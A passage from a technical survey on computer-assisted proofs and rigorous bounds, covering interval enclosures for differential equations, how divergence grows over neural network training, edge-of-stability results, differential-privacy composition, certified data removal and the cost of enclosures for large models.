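For example, let f(x) = x² − 2 and X = [1.4, 1.5]. The midpoint is 1.45, f(1.45) is 0.1025, and the slopes of f on X lie in [2.8, 3.0]. Subtracting 0.1025/[2.8, 3.0] from the midpoint gives about [1.413, 1.416], which lies inside X and so proves that X contains exactly one square root of 2. For a periodic orbit, f is the difference between the return map and its starting point. The method works even if the orbit is unstable, because it needs good bounds for only one period. For the Lorenz equations, Barrio and colleagues proved that each orbit in their database exists within an interval of size 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

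The same strategy works for equations whose state is a whole function. In the Mackey–Glass equation, the rate of change depends on the present value and on the value one delay earlier:

x′(t) = βx(t − τ)/(1 + x(t − τ)ⁿ) − γx(t).

To continue a solution, a program needs all its values over the last time interval of length τ. Szczelina and Zgliczyński divide that time interval into p pieces and store, for each piece, a polynomial of degree k and an interval bounding the next derivative. Together with the present value, this takes p(k + 2) + 1 numbers or intervals, or 193 for 32 pieces of degree 4. At each step, most pieces move back one place, and the program computes only the newest one.

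The paper proves that periodic orbits exist for n = 6 and n = 8, on either side of the first period doubling. The argument requires a convex set of functions that the return map sends into itself. A fixed-point theorem then guarantees that the map leaves some function in the set unchanged. In infinitely many dimensions the theorem also requires compactness, which follows from the equation because its solutions become smoother with each delay that passes. Simulations suggest that the orbits attract nearby solutions, but the proof does not establish this.

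Other researchers do not integrate forward at all. Szczelina and Zgliczyński describe work that treats a periodic solution of a delay equation as a boundary value problem, in which the unknown is the entire loop and the condition is that its ends meet. The work then uses a version of Newton's method to prove that a solution exists near an approximate one.

### Strong damping and partial differential equations

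Szczelina and Zgliczyński also mention many computer-assisted proofs for dissipative partial differential equations, equations that describe quantities that vary in space and lose energy over time. Like the proofs for delay equations, these proofs combine rigorous integration with geometric arguments about return maps or invariant sets.

Damping suppresses errors, but it can also force a program to take very short steps. When heat spreads along a rod, a temperature pattern with k waves decays at a rate proportional to k². With 100 such patterns, the fastest decays 10,000 times as quickly as the slowest. General-purpose methods have to take steps short enough for the fastest pattern even after it has disappeared. Such systems are called stiff. Efficient integrators with guaranteed bounds for them have long been an open problem, according to *On high precision integration of stiff differential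 equations* (van der Hoeven, 2018). Gradient descent has a similar difficulty because the direction of sharpest curvature limits the learning rate for all the others.

### From short flights to statements about infinite time

A program can search for a region that maps into itself when none is known in advance. Berz and Makino divide the space into boxes and follow each box for a fixed time. They draw an arrow from one box to another unless the computation proves that no trajectory leads there. Every real trajectory follows the arrows, so the system can never leave a group of boxes with no arrow leading out. Overestimation can hide such a group by adding false arrows, but it cannot make a group appear closed when trajectories do leave it.

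The computation for the Duffing equation started with 144 boxes, which splitting increased to 343. It took about 20 minutes at an accuracy of 10⁻⁵ and 100 minutes at 10⁻¹⁰. As with Zhang and Yap's subdivision, the number of boxes multiplies with every extra variable.

Shadowing is another way around the problem. It proves that some exact trajectory, from a slightly different starting point, stays close to the computed one. A talk abstract published by the Fields Institute (2011) describes a version that interval arithmetic can check and that applies to infinitely long orbits, and gives a proof of chaos in the Tinkerbell map as an example. Shadowing is usually too weak for a safety guarantee, because it shows only that one nearby trajectory behaves well, and the certificate has to cover all of them.

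Particles in an accelerator can circulate for far longer than any step-by-step method can follow. In the Tevatron, a ring 6.28 km around, particles moving at almost the speed of light had to circulate for about ten hours. That is about 1.7 billion circuits, each past some 10,000 magnets. (Makino and Berz (2017), in *Verified Computations Using Taylor Models and Their Applications*, give 20 billion circuits, but they count ten hours as 400,000 seconds instead of 36,000.) Makino and Berz instead compute a map for the motion and study its stability with perturbation theory and Lyapunov functions, quantities used to bound how far a particle can stray.

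### What the long runs share

Apart from the delay and partial differential equations, the systems in these studies have between two and six variables. The delay equation needs far more numbers, but its solutions keep getting smoother, which damps most of the extra directions. Asteroid orbits have no such damping, but they can be followed for decades because the real uncertainty grows slowly and the program tracks only six variables. For chaotic motion, the infinite-time results rely on short trajectory segments together with a set that maps into itself, a fixed point or a shadowing argument.

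The equations are also smooth wherever the programs need them to be. An expansion of degree 20 is useful only if the function has that many derivatives. In a network with ReLU units, the gradient can jump when a unit switches on or off, so two almost identical weight vectors may receive noticeably different updates.

Neural networks also tend to have many flat directions, like the curve xy = 1 in the two-weight model. A small persistent push along such a direction can eventually carry the weights out of any bounded region, unless weight decay or projection prevents this.

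## How fast must a valid bound on a training run grow?

As with chaotic differential equations, even a perfect enclosure of a training run has to grow with the true spread of the possible trajectories. How fast that spread can grow depends mainly on how much one update can stretch the distance between two nearby weight vectors.

### One inequality, three regimes

Suppose two training runs start from the same weights and differ in one respect, such as a single training example or the rounding of the arithmetic. Let dₜ be the distance between their weights after t updates. If an update can multiply an existing distance by at most L, and the difference between the runs adds at most b, then

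dₜ₊₁ ≤ L·dₜ + b.

Starting from zero, the bound is b after one update, Lb + b after two and L²b + Lb + b after three. The general formula is

dₜ ≤ b(Lᵗ − 1)/(L − 1), or bt if L is exactly 1.

If L is below 1, the total never exceeds b/(1 − L). The table uses b = 0.001.

| Updates | L = 0.99 | L = 1 | L = 1.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.063 | 0.1 | 0.17 |
| 1,000 | 0.100 | 1 | 2,096 |
| 10,000 | 0.100 | 10 | 1.6 × 10⁴² |

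A one percent difference in L therefore determines whether the bound is useful. To keep an initial uncertainty from growing more than a thousandfold over 10,000 updates, L must average no more than about 1.0007.

For gradient descent, L depends on curvature. In a direction with curvature h, an update with learning rate a multiplies a small difference by 1 − ah, so any conclusion about L depends on the assumptions made about h.

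| Assumption about the loss | Curvature | L |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly convex | Between γ and c, with γ above 0 | 1 − aγ, if a ≤ 1/c |
| Convex | Between 0 and c | 1, if a ≤ 2/c |
| Smooth only | Between −c and c | 1 + ac |

### Stability of stochastic gradient descent

Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, applied this recursion to generalisation. They call a training procedure uniformly stable if replacing any one training example changes the expected loss on any test example by at most some small amount. That amount also limits the expected gap between training loss and loss on new data.

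The proof follows two runs that make the same random choices on datasets differing in one of n examples. Each update uses one example. Usually both runs use the same example, and the distance between them grows by at most a factor of L. With probability 1/n, the update uses the example that differs, which adds at most 2aG to the distance if no gradient is longer than G. On average, b is therefore 2aG/n.

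With n = 50,000 examples, G = 1, a learning rate of a = 0.01 and T = 100,000 updates, the expected distance for a convex loss is at most 2GaT/n = 0.04. For a strongly convex loss with γ = 0.01, it is at most 2G/(γn) = 0.004, no matter how long training continues.

For a non-convex loss with c = 10, L is 1.1, and 100,000 updates multiply a difference by up to 10⁴¹³⁹. Hardt and colleagues avoid this explosion by letting the learning rate fall at least as fast as k/t, for some constant k. The factors 1 + ck/t then multiply to roughly Tᶜᵏ, which is a power of T instead of an exponential. They also use the fact that a random order rarely reaches the altered example during the first few updates, when the learning rate is highest. For losses between 0 and 1, the result is

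(1 + 1/(ck))/(n − 1) · (2kG²)^(1/(ck+1)) · T^(ck/(ck+1)).

With k = 0.1 and the other figures as before, the bound is about 0.006, which is an excellent guarantee. But it stays small largely because the weights hardly move. The learning rates in such a run add up to only 1.2, which a constant rate of 0.01 reaches in 121 updates.

It is also an average over random orders of the data. A certificate for one fixed order, like those of Sosnin and colleagues, must hold even if the altered example comes early. For full-batch gradient descent, which uses every example in every update, Hardt and colleagues could not prove any reasonable stability without convexity.

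Their experiments already suggested that the exponential bound was much too loose. They trained image networks and language networks in pairs, with the two datasets in each pair differing in one example. The distance between the two networks' weights grew slower than linearly with time, though it grew faster when the altered example came at the very beginning.

### Training at the edge of stability

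The generic factor 1 + ac matters because, in practice, ac climbs away from zero during training. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) reports that during full-batch gradient descent, the sharpness, meaning the largest curvature of the training loss, tended to rise until it reached 2/a and then hovered at or just above that value.

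When the curvature h is 2/a, the multiplier 1 − ah is −1. On a quadratic loss, any higher curvature makes the weights oscillate with growing amplitude and diverge. In one run with a = 0.01, the oscillations grew after the sharpness passed 200, and the loss spiked about 215 updates later. But training then recovered, and the loss kept falling, though not at every update.

Lowering the learning rate doesn't keep ac small. When Cohen and colleagues cut the rate from 2/200 to 2/300 in the middle of a run, the sharpness immediately started rising again and stopped near 300. A low enough rate does avoid the edge, but training then takes more updates. One small network needed 3,700 updates at such a rate and 1,000 at a higher one. For a standard image network trained with extremely small steps, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6, so staying below the edge would have required a rate under 0.0009.

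At the edge, ac = 2 and the generic factor is 3. After 100 updates the bound has grown by a factor of 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, so the bound on the effect of a 10⁻¹⁶ rounding error is 5 × 10³¹. Weight decay can't make the bound shrink. Hardt and colleagues show that a decay of μ lowers the factor to 1 + a(c − μ), which is below 1 only if μ exceeds c. At the edge this requires aμ above 2, but the rule holds only up to aμ = 1.

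The threshold takes a different form for other optimisers. Cohen and colleagues found that with ordinary momentum of 0.9, the sharpness levels off at 3.8/a. For Adam, which rescales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) gives the threshold for the rescaled curvature as 2/a times (1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁), or 38/a at the usual β₁ = 0.9. Andreyev and Beneventano report in *Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2024) that with small random batches, the curvature of each batch's loss along that batch's own gradient settles at 2/a, while the largest curvature of the full loss is generally lower.

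Language models also mostly train at the edge of stability. Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, examined pretraining runs of models with up to 787 million parameters. At a typical checkpoint, they replaced the loss with its quadratic approximation, removed the effect of negative curvature, and continued training on the approximation. Training remained stable at the actual learning rate but diverged at 1.2 times that rate. Models were not at the edge once the learning rate had decayed far enough, or when the batches were small.

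### Where the factor of 3 goes wrong

A difference triples only in a direction whose curvature is −2/a, equal in size and opposite in sign to the curvature in the sharpest direction. *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) points out that the multiplier in the sharpest direction is near −1, so a step there reverses direction at every update and keeps about the same length. The generic bound ignores the sign of the curvature, much as chained boxes ignore the signs in a matrix.

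Networks do have negative curvature, but it is weaker. In Cai and colleagues' runs, it was generally less than a tenth as strong as the largest positive curvature. For plain gradient descent at the edge, that ratio would reduce the factor from 3 to at most 1.2, which is still too large because 1.2¹⁰⁰ is about 80 million.

Negative curvature also persists. Cai and colleagues found it in every pretraining run they studied. It makes the quadratic approximation diverge at any learning rate a, because 1 + a|h| is always greater than 1. Lowering the rate only slows the divergence. So real networks are not, strictly speaking, in either of the two comfortable regimes, and at almost any moment some small difference between two runs is growing.

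Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, found a similar discrepancy for positive curvatures. In a small transformer, several curvatures were 5% to 14% above 2/a, which corresponds to multipliers between −1.1 and −1.28. Even a multiplier of −1.1, applied a hundred times, gives a factor of about 14,000. Yet training continued, and the curvature along the step the optimiser took was 2/a.

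In the two-weight model, training can be unstable near a minimum and still remain bounded. Suppose the target is 1, the learning rate is 1.1, and x stays equal to y. The curvature at x = 1 is 2, so ac is 2.2 and the multiplier is −1.2. If two runs start at 0.999 and 1.001, the gap between them therefore grows by about 20% per update at first. After a few dozen updates, both runs alternate between 0.815 and 1.116, with one at the lower value when the other is at the higher, so the gap stays at 0.30.

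Two runs in the same phase converge. The update doubles a small difference between them near 1.116, then shrinks it to an eleventh near 0.815, so the difference falls by 82% every two updates. A bound that assumes the larger factor at every update grows by a factor of about 2 × 10³⁰ in a hundred updates. The single-step check used earlier for the disputed target avoids this growth because the update maps the interval [0.79, 1.12] into itself.

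The curvature also responds to the oscillation in larger networks. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) summarises an account in which oscillation along the sharpest direction pushes the weights towards flatter regions, which brings the sharpness back to about 2/a. A certificate that extrapolates from the derivatives at one point misses this correction. A certificate that covers the whole range of the oscillation could in principle capture it, but nobody knows of a usable invariant region for a large network.

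### How far real runs diverge

A valid bound must cover at least the divergence measured in experiments. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of an image network on identical batches after slightly altering one. At the start of training, changing a single weight was enough to send the copies to different solutions, and averaging their weights raised the loss. Half a percent of the way through training, the same changes had much less effect. After the halfway point, only changes about a tenth as large as the initial weights still mattered.

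The distance between the copies did not grow exponentially over training, contrary to the linear theory. Exponential growth does occur in some settings. *Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial neural networks* (2025) reports a clear exponential phase over about 30 passes through the data in a shallow network trained on handwritten digits at a large learning rate.

*Learned, Then Lost* (Speck and Shepard, 2026) has the most detailed record for a language model. Speck and Shepard trained pairs of 124-million-parameter GPT-2 models that were identical to the last bit until step 200, when the learning rate reached its peak. At that step, they replaced one of the 256 rows of text in the batch for one model in each pair. The rest of their training was identical. The table gives the distances between paired models, averaged over eight pairs.

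| Step | Distance between the two models | Average growth per update since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 249 | 1.38 | – |
| 299 | 8.72 | 3.8% |
| 5,049 | 219.7 | 0.07% |
| 9,535 | 236.9 | 0.002% |

If the early rate of 3.8% had persisted, the final distance would have been about 10¹⁴⁹. Models trained from different random starting weights ended up 533 apart, so a single row of text moved the model almost half as far as new starting weights did.

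Any sound enclosure for this run must therefore be at least 237 across in some direction. An enclosure that wide may still be useful. If it is convex, it also contains the straight line between the two models, and along that line the loss rose by only about 0.15, compared with 4.9 between models from different starts. The content of the row did not seem to matter. Fluent prose and random characters gave nearly the same distances, and Speck and Shepard could no longer detect any memory of the passage at the end of training.

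However, a model's behaviour can change a lot while its loss changes little. *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) altered the weights of a 77-million-parameter language model by a nominal 10⁻⁵, then trained the original and altered versions on the same data. Starting from step 2,000, the two versions' weights differed by about 40% of their size after another 1,000 updates, and the models disagreed on the most likely next word 27% of the time. Starting from step 4,000, the weights differed by less than 1.5% and the models disagreed 1% to 1.5% of the time. The average loss hardly differed in either case. A specification about average accuracy might therefore still hold after a divergence that would violate a specification about particular answers.

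Much of this contrast reflects the learning rate. Across ten checkpoints, the learning rate correlated at 0.98 with how far the two versions' updates had separated, while the sensitivity score that Liu and colleagues propose correlated at 0.64. They also found that changing the weights by 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁴ led to similar separations, because both had time to reach the plateau. At a sensitive checkpoint, knowing the starting weights a hundred times more accurately therefore does very little to reduce the eventual separation.

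Rounding alone can start such a divergence. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) describes reinforcement learning runs that differed only in how the hardware grouped and ordered its additions, which was enough to redirect training. Repeating a run with the same execution settings reproduced it bit for bit in all five attempts.

The worst time to start a chain of enclosures is therefore early in training. Starting from a trained model with a low learning rate keeps the true spread small, which is consistent with the higher certified accuracy that Lorenz and colleagues obtained when they trained on clean data first.

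### Guarantees that survive thousands of updates

Some guarantees do last for a whole training run, and they do it by measuring something other than the distance between weights. The best known is differential privacy, mentioned earlier for predictions, which uses noise to hide whether any one person's data was used. Sosnin and colleagues give the standard definition, for a training procedure M that uses randomness. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets A and B that differ in one example and any set S of possible results,

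P(M(A) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(B) ∈ S) + δ.

DP-SGD, the usual way to train a model under this definition, clips each example's gradient to a fixed maximum length and adds random noise to every update.

Each noisy update satisfies the definition whatever weights it starts from. The next update may greatly stretch the distance between two runs, but it also stretches the noise, and applying the same calculation to both results can't make the two datasets easier to tell apart. In the recursion, L is therefore 1 for every update, regardless of curvature, and only the b terms add up. This argument fails without noise, because a deterministic run ends at one exact weight vector for each dataset, and an observer who can repeat the run can tell two such vectors apart however close they are.

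If every update has ε = 0.01 and δ = 0, simple addition gives 10,000 × 0.01 = 100 for 10,000 updates. This is vacuous, since e¹⁰⁰ is about 3 × 10⁴³. The advanced composition theorem does much better. For k updates and a small allowed failure probability δ′, the total is

ε√(2k ln(1/δ′)) + kε(e^ε − 1).

With δ′ = 10⁻⁵, the two terms are 4.8 and 1.0, for a total of about 5.8.

| Updates | Simple addition | Advanced composition, δ′ = 10⁻⁵ |
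|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.49 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1.6 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 5.8 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 25 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 148 |

The saving comes from averaging. Each update gives the observer some evidence for one dataset or the other, measured as the logarithm of a probability ratio between −0.01 and 0.01. Because of the noise, this evidence often favors the wrong dataset. It averages about 0.0001 per update, which adds up to 1 over 10,000 updates. The random variation around that average typically adds no more than 0.01 × √10,000 = 1, and the theorem includes a margin for unlucky runs. Simple addition assumes instead that all 10,000 pieces of evidence are as strong as possible and favor the same dataset. The sum of the averages still grows in proportion to k, so it eventually dominates the total.

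### Publishing only the final weights

Composition theorems assume that the observer sees the weights after every update. Most developers release only the final weights, so the noise added in earlier updates helps hide what those updates revealed.

A model with one weight and a quadratic loss shows the effect. Let each update multiply deviations by q, let the disputed example shift each update by at most s, and let the noise have standard deviation σ. An observer of all k updates can compare a combined shift of s√k with noise of size σ. An observer of the final weight sees a shift of s(1 + q + … + qᵏ⁻¹), but the noise has built up as well. The ratio of shift to noise approaches

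(s/σ)·√((1 + q)/(1 − q)).

For q = 0.99 the square root is about 14.1, the same as for an observer who sees 199 updates. The bound stays within this limit whether training runs for 10,000 updates or ten million. An expanding update with q = 1.01 has nearly the same limit, because later updates magnify the early noise along with the early shift. The bound keeps growing as fast as if every update were public only when q = 1.

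Proofs that the bound on privacy loss levels off in real training problems need assumptions. *Differential Privacy Dynamics of Langevin Diffusion and Noisy Gradient Descent* (Chourasia, Ye and Shokri, 2021) assumes smooth, strongly convex loss functions. *Privacy of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Altschuler and Talwar, 2022) assumes only convexity and smoothness, but requires the weights to stay in a bounded set. Its bound levels off after roughly nD/(aG) updates, where D is the diameter of the set. This is about the number of updates one example would need to push the weights from one side of the set to the other. With 50,000 examples, a learning rate of 0.01, and D and G both equal to 1, it is five million updates, and many runs would finish before then.

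*Convergent Privacy Loss of Noisy-SGD without Convexity and Smoothness* (Chien and Li, 2024) extends the result to non-convex losses. It still requires that the weights stay in a bounded set and that the gradients don't change too abruptly from one weight vector to another. Some such condition is unavoidable. *It's Our Loss* (Annamalai, 2024) constructs a non-convex loss for which the final weights reveal as much as the whole sequence of weights.

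### Error budgets for deleted data

Machine unlearning involves a different kind of chain, a series of requests to delete people's data. Retraining from scratch after every request would be exact but would take a lot of compute. One method, SISA, reduces the compute by training separate models on separate shards of the data, as the voting method does, and retraining only the affected models. No error accumulates, but Sosnin and colleagues note that splitting the data may make the models worse.

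Certified removal accepts a small error and keeps count of it. Chuan Guo and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, developed the method for linear models with a strongly convex loss. It works as follows:

1. Before training, add a random linear term to the loss, with standard deviation σ in each weight. This shifts the trained weights by an unknown amount.
2. To delete an example, use the curvature of the loss to estimate where the optimum moves without it, and move the weights there in one step.
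3. Bound the gradient that remains at the new weights. It would be zero if the step had reached the new optimum exactly.
4. Add this bound to a running total. When the total exceeds σε/κ, retrain from scratch and reset it to zero.

The permitted failure probability δ determines κ through δ = 1.5·e^(−κ²/2). As long as the total stays within the budget, the random term hides the error, and the model is statistically almost indistinguishable from one that never saw the deleted examples. For σ = 1, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁴, κ is about 4.4 and the budget is about 0.23. If each deletion leaves a gradient of at most 0.001, the model can handle about 228 deletions before it needs retraining.

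The errors add rather than multiply, because each deletion leaves at most the old remaining gradient plus a new one. This result depends on the loss being convex. Sosnin and colleagues warn that estimating a deletion's effect this way can produce inaccurate certificates for non-convex models.

### Privacy is not safety

Differential privacy limits the influence of each training example, which can sometimes protect a safety specification. Suppose that training on clean data, with fresh noise each time, produces an unsafe model in 0.1% of runs. If an adversary alters one example, that rate becomes at most e^ε times as high, plus δ. Ignoring δ, the bound is 0.27% for ε = 1, which may be acceptable, but 33% for the ε = 5.8 calculated earlier. The guarantee also weakens quickly as the adversary controls more data, because altering 100 examples multiplies ε by 100. Applying the bound also requires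 knowing the failure rate on clean data, which testing a single finished model cannot establish.

Private training offers no protection against a danger that doesn't depend on any one example. If thousands of documents teach a model the same harmful skill, each has little influence, so the model can learn the skill even when training is perfectly private. The noise added for privacy may also do damage, and Sosnin and colleagues mention discriminatory effects as a known risk of private training.

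Certified removal has a similar gap, because it compares the model with one retrained on the remaining data, however that retrained model behaves. If the deleted examples were the ones that taught the model to refuse dangerous requests, a perfect removal eliminates the refusals too.

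## Which remedies could work on networks with millions of weights?

The enclosures that limit wrapping do so by recording how pairs of variables are related, and a million weights form about half a trillion pairs. Storing that much information takes a lot of memory but is possible. The larger difficulty is that these methods also rely on smoothness and contraction, which network training may lack.

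### The cost of each enclosure

Lohner's QR method, which encloses the possible weights in a rotated box, factors a new matrix at every update. For d weights, this takes about d³ operations, or 10¹⁸ for a million weights. A machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second would need about 17 minutes per update and 116 days for 10,000 updates. With a billion weights, a single update would take about 30,000 years.

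Keeping the same rotated coordinates for the whole run needs only one factorisation. Revol gives the number of operations for n steps as roughly d³ + nd², which comes to about 17 minutes for all 10,000 updates. But the directions of curvature change during training, so coordinates chosen at the start may fit badly later.

The table shows the storage that each enclosure needs for a million weights, at eight bytes per number.

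| Enclosure | Numbers stored | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ball | 10⁶ | 8 MB |
| Box | 2 × 10⁶ | 16 MB |
| Taylor models of degree 2, 100 uncertain quantities | 5 × 10⁹ | 41 GB |
| Rotated box | 10¹² | 8 TB |
| Zonotope with a million directions | 10¹² | 8 TB |
| Taylor models of degree 2, a million uncertain quantities | 5 × 10¹⁷ | 4 million TB |

For a network with d weights, a zonotope needs at least d direction vectors of length d if every weight can vary independently, and each update can add d more. Affine arithmetic describes the same sets. In Revol's tests with 100 variables, it took over 70 seconds, while every other method took less than 0.2 seconds.

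In the last row, each weight has its own polynomial with 5 × 10¹¹ coefficients. With only 100 uncertain quantities, such as labels that might be wrong, the polynomials are small enough to compute, but keeping the million remainders from wrapping still takes the same computing resources as the QR method.

With 10,000 weights, a QR step takes about 10¹² operations and 800 MB of memory. The methods that track shape are therefore practical for small models and small parts of large ones.

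### The ReLU obstacle

A Taylor model has a small remainder only if the function is smooth. The slope of a ReLU unit jumps from 0 to 1 as its input passes zero, and the gradient used in training depends on that slope.

Suppose a model outputs max(w, 0), the target is 1, and the loss is half the squared error. For positive w the gradient is w − 1, and for negative w it is 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, one update moves w = 0.001 to about 0.101, and further updates bring it close to 1, but w = −0.001 never moves. A polynomial is continuous, so it can't match the jump of 0.1 at w = 0. On any interval around zero, however narrow, a polynomial of any degree needs a remainder that extends at least 0.05 to either side.

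Running a network forwards is easier to bound because a ReLU unit's output has a kink but no jump. Müller, Fischer and colleagues (2021), in *Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks*, enclose the kink between two parallel lines. If the input z lies between −r and r, the output lies within r/4 of z/2 + r/4. Halving r halves this error, whereas it would cut the error for a smooth function to about a quarter.

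Large batches make the jumps in the gradient smaller, since each example contributes only a small share of the average. But the enclosure has to account for every jump that could occur at any weight vector inside it, and a wider enclosure contains more jumps.

Smooth activation functions remove the jumps, and many language models already use them. The softplus function ln(1 + eᶻ) resembles a ReLU, but its slope changes by only 0.0005 between z = −0.001 and z = 0.001. The benefit shrinks as the bend gets sharper. The sharper version ln(1 + e^(βz))/β, with β > 1, is closer to a ReLU, but its Taylor series around zero converges only when |z| is below π/β.

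The alternative is to split the enclosure at each kink and bound the smooth pieces separately. Each unit that could be either on or off for a given example may double the number of pieces, so twenty such cases can produce about a million. MIBP-Cert's yes-or-no variables encode the same choices and leave the search to a solver, which is one reason it has handled only small networks.

### Zonotopes for linear regression

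Linear models have no kinks and usually few weights. In *Learning from Uncertain Data*, Zhu, Feng and colleagues (2024) carried zonotopes through the training of such models. Their system, Zorro, represents missing or doubtful training data entries as shared unknowns and applies gradient descent to all possible versions of the data at once.

Doing this exactly is impractical because each update multiplies the unknowns in the weights by those in the data, so the expressions grow exponentially. Zhu and colleagues therefore replace the products with new unknowns and merge these into a rotated box. This keeps the expressions short but doesn't guarantee convergence. In one of their examples, the zonotopes kept growing even though a bounded zonotope contained every optimal model.

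Their solution is to calculate directly an enclosure that the update maps onto itself. It has three parts:

1. the ordinary solution for the midpoint of the data;
2. a correction proportional to the unknowns in the data;
3. a rotated box for everything else.

The first two have explicit formulas. The half-widths k of the box satisfy k = c + Ck, where c is the slack that each update adds and the matrix C gives the effect of the old widths on the new ones. This linear system has one equation per weight.

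A simplified case with one weight shows how it works. Let the loss be ½hw² − w, where the curvature h = 1 + 0.2ε is uncertain and ε lies between −1 and 1. The optimum is 1/h, which lies between 0.833 and 1.25. The midpoint solution is 1 and the correction is −0.2ε, which leaves products of size at most 0.04 + 0.2k. With learning rate a, the half-width after one update is

k′ = (1 − a)k + a(0.04 + 0.2k).

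Setting k′ = k gives k = 0.05, so the enclosure is [0.75, 1.25]. This enclosure is the same for any small learning rate and no longer depends on the number of updates.

Such an enclosure exists only if the loss is curved enough to outweigh the uncertainty. Zhu and colleagues use ridge regression, which adds a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared weights. They prove that a solution exists if λ is at least a threshold β that depends on the data. In each direction of the rotated box, λ and the curvature together have to outweigh the uncertainty coming from all directions. However, the condition should require λ to be strictly greater than β. If h could vary by 1 instead of 0.2 in the example above, the unpenalised problem would lie exactly at the threshold, but the equation would become k = 1 + k, which has no solution.

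Zhu and colleagues report that β is usually zero in practice, so any positive penalty is enough. When β isn't zero, they split the uncertain data into smaller sets and solve the problem for each one, but the number of sets can grow exponentially with the dimension.

Zorro was tested on fuel consumption for 392 cars and medical charges for 1,338 people. A prediction counted as robust if its possible range was narrower than a set limit, which for the cars was 5% of the range of the labels. When only labels were uncertain, Zorro certified every test prediction as robust at levels of uncertainty where an earlier interval method failed on most of them. Its bounds were looser when features were uncertain, because the calculation then multiplies more unknowns together.

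The same condition would be hard to meet in a large network. The uncertainties add up over all the weights, and in a flat direction, where there is no curvature to help, the penalty alone has to outweigh them. Zhu and colleagues say that extending their method to other kinds of model is challenging. Their enclosure also covers only fully trained models, so a run that stops early can end outside it.

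### Iterations that converge to one answer

Müller and colleagues bounded larger nonlinear iterations, though not training. They studied networks that apply the same layer repeatedly until the result stops changing. The weights are fixed and the input image is uncertain. The network's design guarantees that each image leads to exactly one final result.

The Craft method computes an enclosure of the possible states after each step. Once a new enclosure lies inside the previous one, it contains every result to which the iteration can converge, because all later exact steps stay inside it. The standard technique for loops instead keeps the union of all possible final states, which can be much larger. In a small test computing the square roots of numbers between 16 and 25, the standard technique gave the range from 0 to infinity, while Craft found a bounded enclosure in 18 steps.

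Checking exactly whether one zonotope contains another is infeasible in high dimensions, and a known approximation takes about p⁶ operations for p variables. Müller and colleagues combine a box with a zonotope that has exactly p directions, which reduces this to about p³ operations. For 800 variables, that is about 5 × 10⁸ operations instead of 2.6 × 10¹⁷. For a million variables, each check would still take about 10¹⁸ operations.

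The networks had between 40 and 800 variables, and Craft found an enclosure for all 100 test images on each one. On a network with 648 variables, it proved that 68 of 100 handwritten digits kept their correct label when every pixel could change by 0.05. At most 80 could have passed, because the network misclassified the other 20 or attacks on them succeeded. On a network with 87 variables, the full method certified 30 images, while boxes alone certified none.

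Enlarging the enclosures helped because a loose enclosure shrinks more at the next step, which makes containment easier to prove. Without the enlargement, Craft found enclosures for only 50 of the 100 images and certified 9.

If every update uses the same data and the first enclosure contains the starting weights, containment bounds all later weights, even when training has no unique endpoint. The bigger problem is that containment requires the update to pull the enclosure inwards in every direction. Along a flat direction, such as the curve xy = 1 in the two-weight model, nothing offsets the slack that each update adds. Müller and colleagues warn that containment may not occur even with exact enclosures. When batches vary, the same region must also satisfy containment for every batch.

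### Neural networks in control loops

Researchers have also bounded neural networks that steer physical systems. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual comparison that tested four tools on 12 such problems. Two of them, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach, use Taylor models for the physical system and linear bounds or zonotopes for the network. A third, CORA, uses polynomial zonotopes, which keep products of the unknowns. The table gives some of CORA's results.

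| System | State variables | Hidden units | Control steps | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car keeping its distance | 6 | 5 layers of 20 | 50 | Verified | 3 s |
| Quadrotor reaching a set height | 12 | 3 layers of 64 | 50 | Verified | 33 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 layers of 256 | 40 | Unknown | 95 s |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, ordinary training | 4 | 2 layers of 64 | 30 | Verified by splitting the set | 412 s |
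| Same robot, robust training | 4 | 2 layers of 64 | 30 | Verified | 2 s |

In the longest problem, a cart balances a pole for ten seconds. The controller has a latency of 0.02 seconds, so if it acts once per interval, it makes 500 decisions. CORA verified this case only after the researchers reduced the starting uncertainty in each variable to 40% of its original size.

The docking network has about 67,000 weights, but the program carries only four state variables from one step to the next. In training, the weights are the state. Even with four variables, CORA's enclosure of the spacecraft's possible states "explodes over time", although simulated paths look stable. The spacecraft's equations of motion are linear, so all the nonlinearity comes from the network.

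The robot results suggest that changing the training could also make the bounds work better. One controller learned from whole sets of states instead of single points, and CORA then verified it about 180 times faster. Similarly, someone who wants to certify a training run could choose smooth activations, a low learning rate and strong weight decay, though these choices may make the model less accurate.

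### Training only part of a network

Updating only the last layer reduces the dimension and simplifies the loss. A layer that maps 512 features to ten scores has 5,130 weights, so a QR step takes only about 10¹¹ operations. With the features fixed, the usual classification loss is smooth and convex, so adding weight decay makes every sufficiently small update a contraction.

In that case even a ball can give a useful bound. Suppose the features have length at most 1, every update uses all 50,000 examples, and weight decay shrinks the weights at a rate of 0.01 times the learning rate. One example's gradient has length at most √2, so by the recursion for contracting updates, replacing an example changes the final weights by at most

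(2√2/50,000)/0.01 ≈ 0.0057,

however long training continues. The gap between two class scores changes by at most 0.008. If an adversary replaces 100 examples, it changes by at most 0.8, and any prediction with a larger lead is certified.

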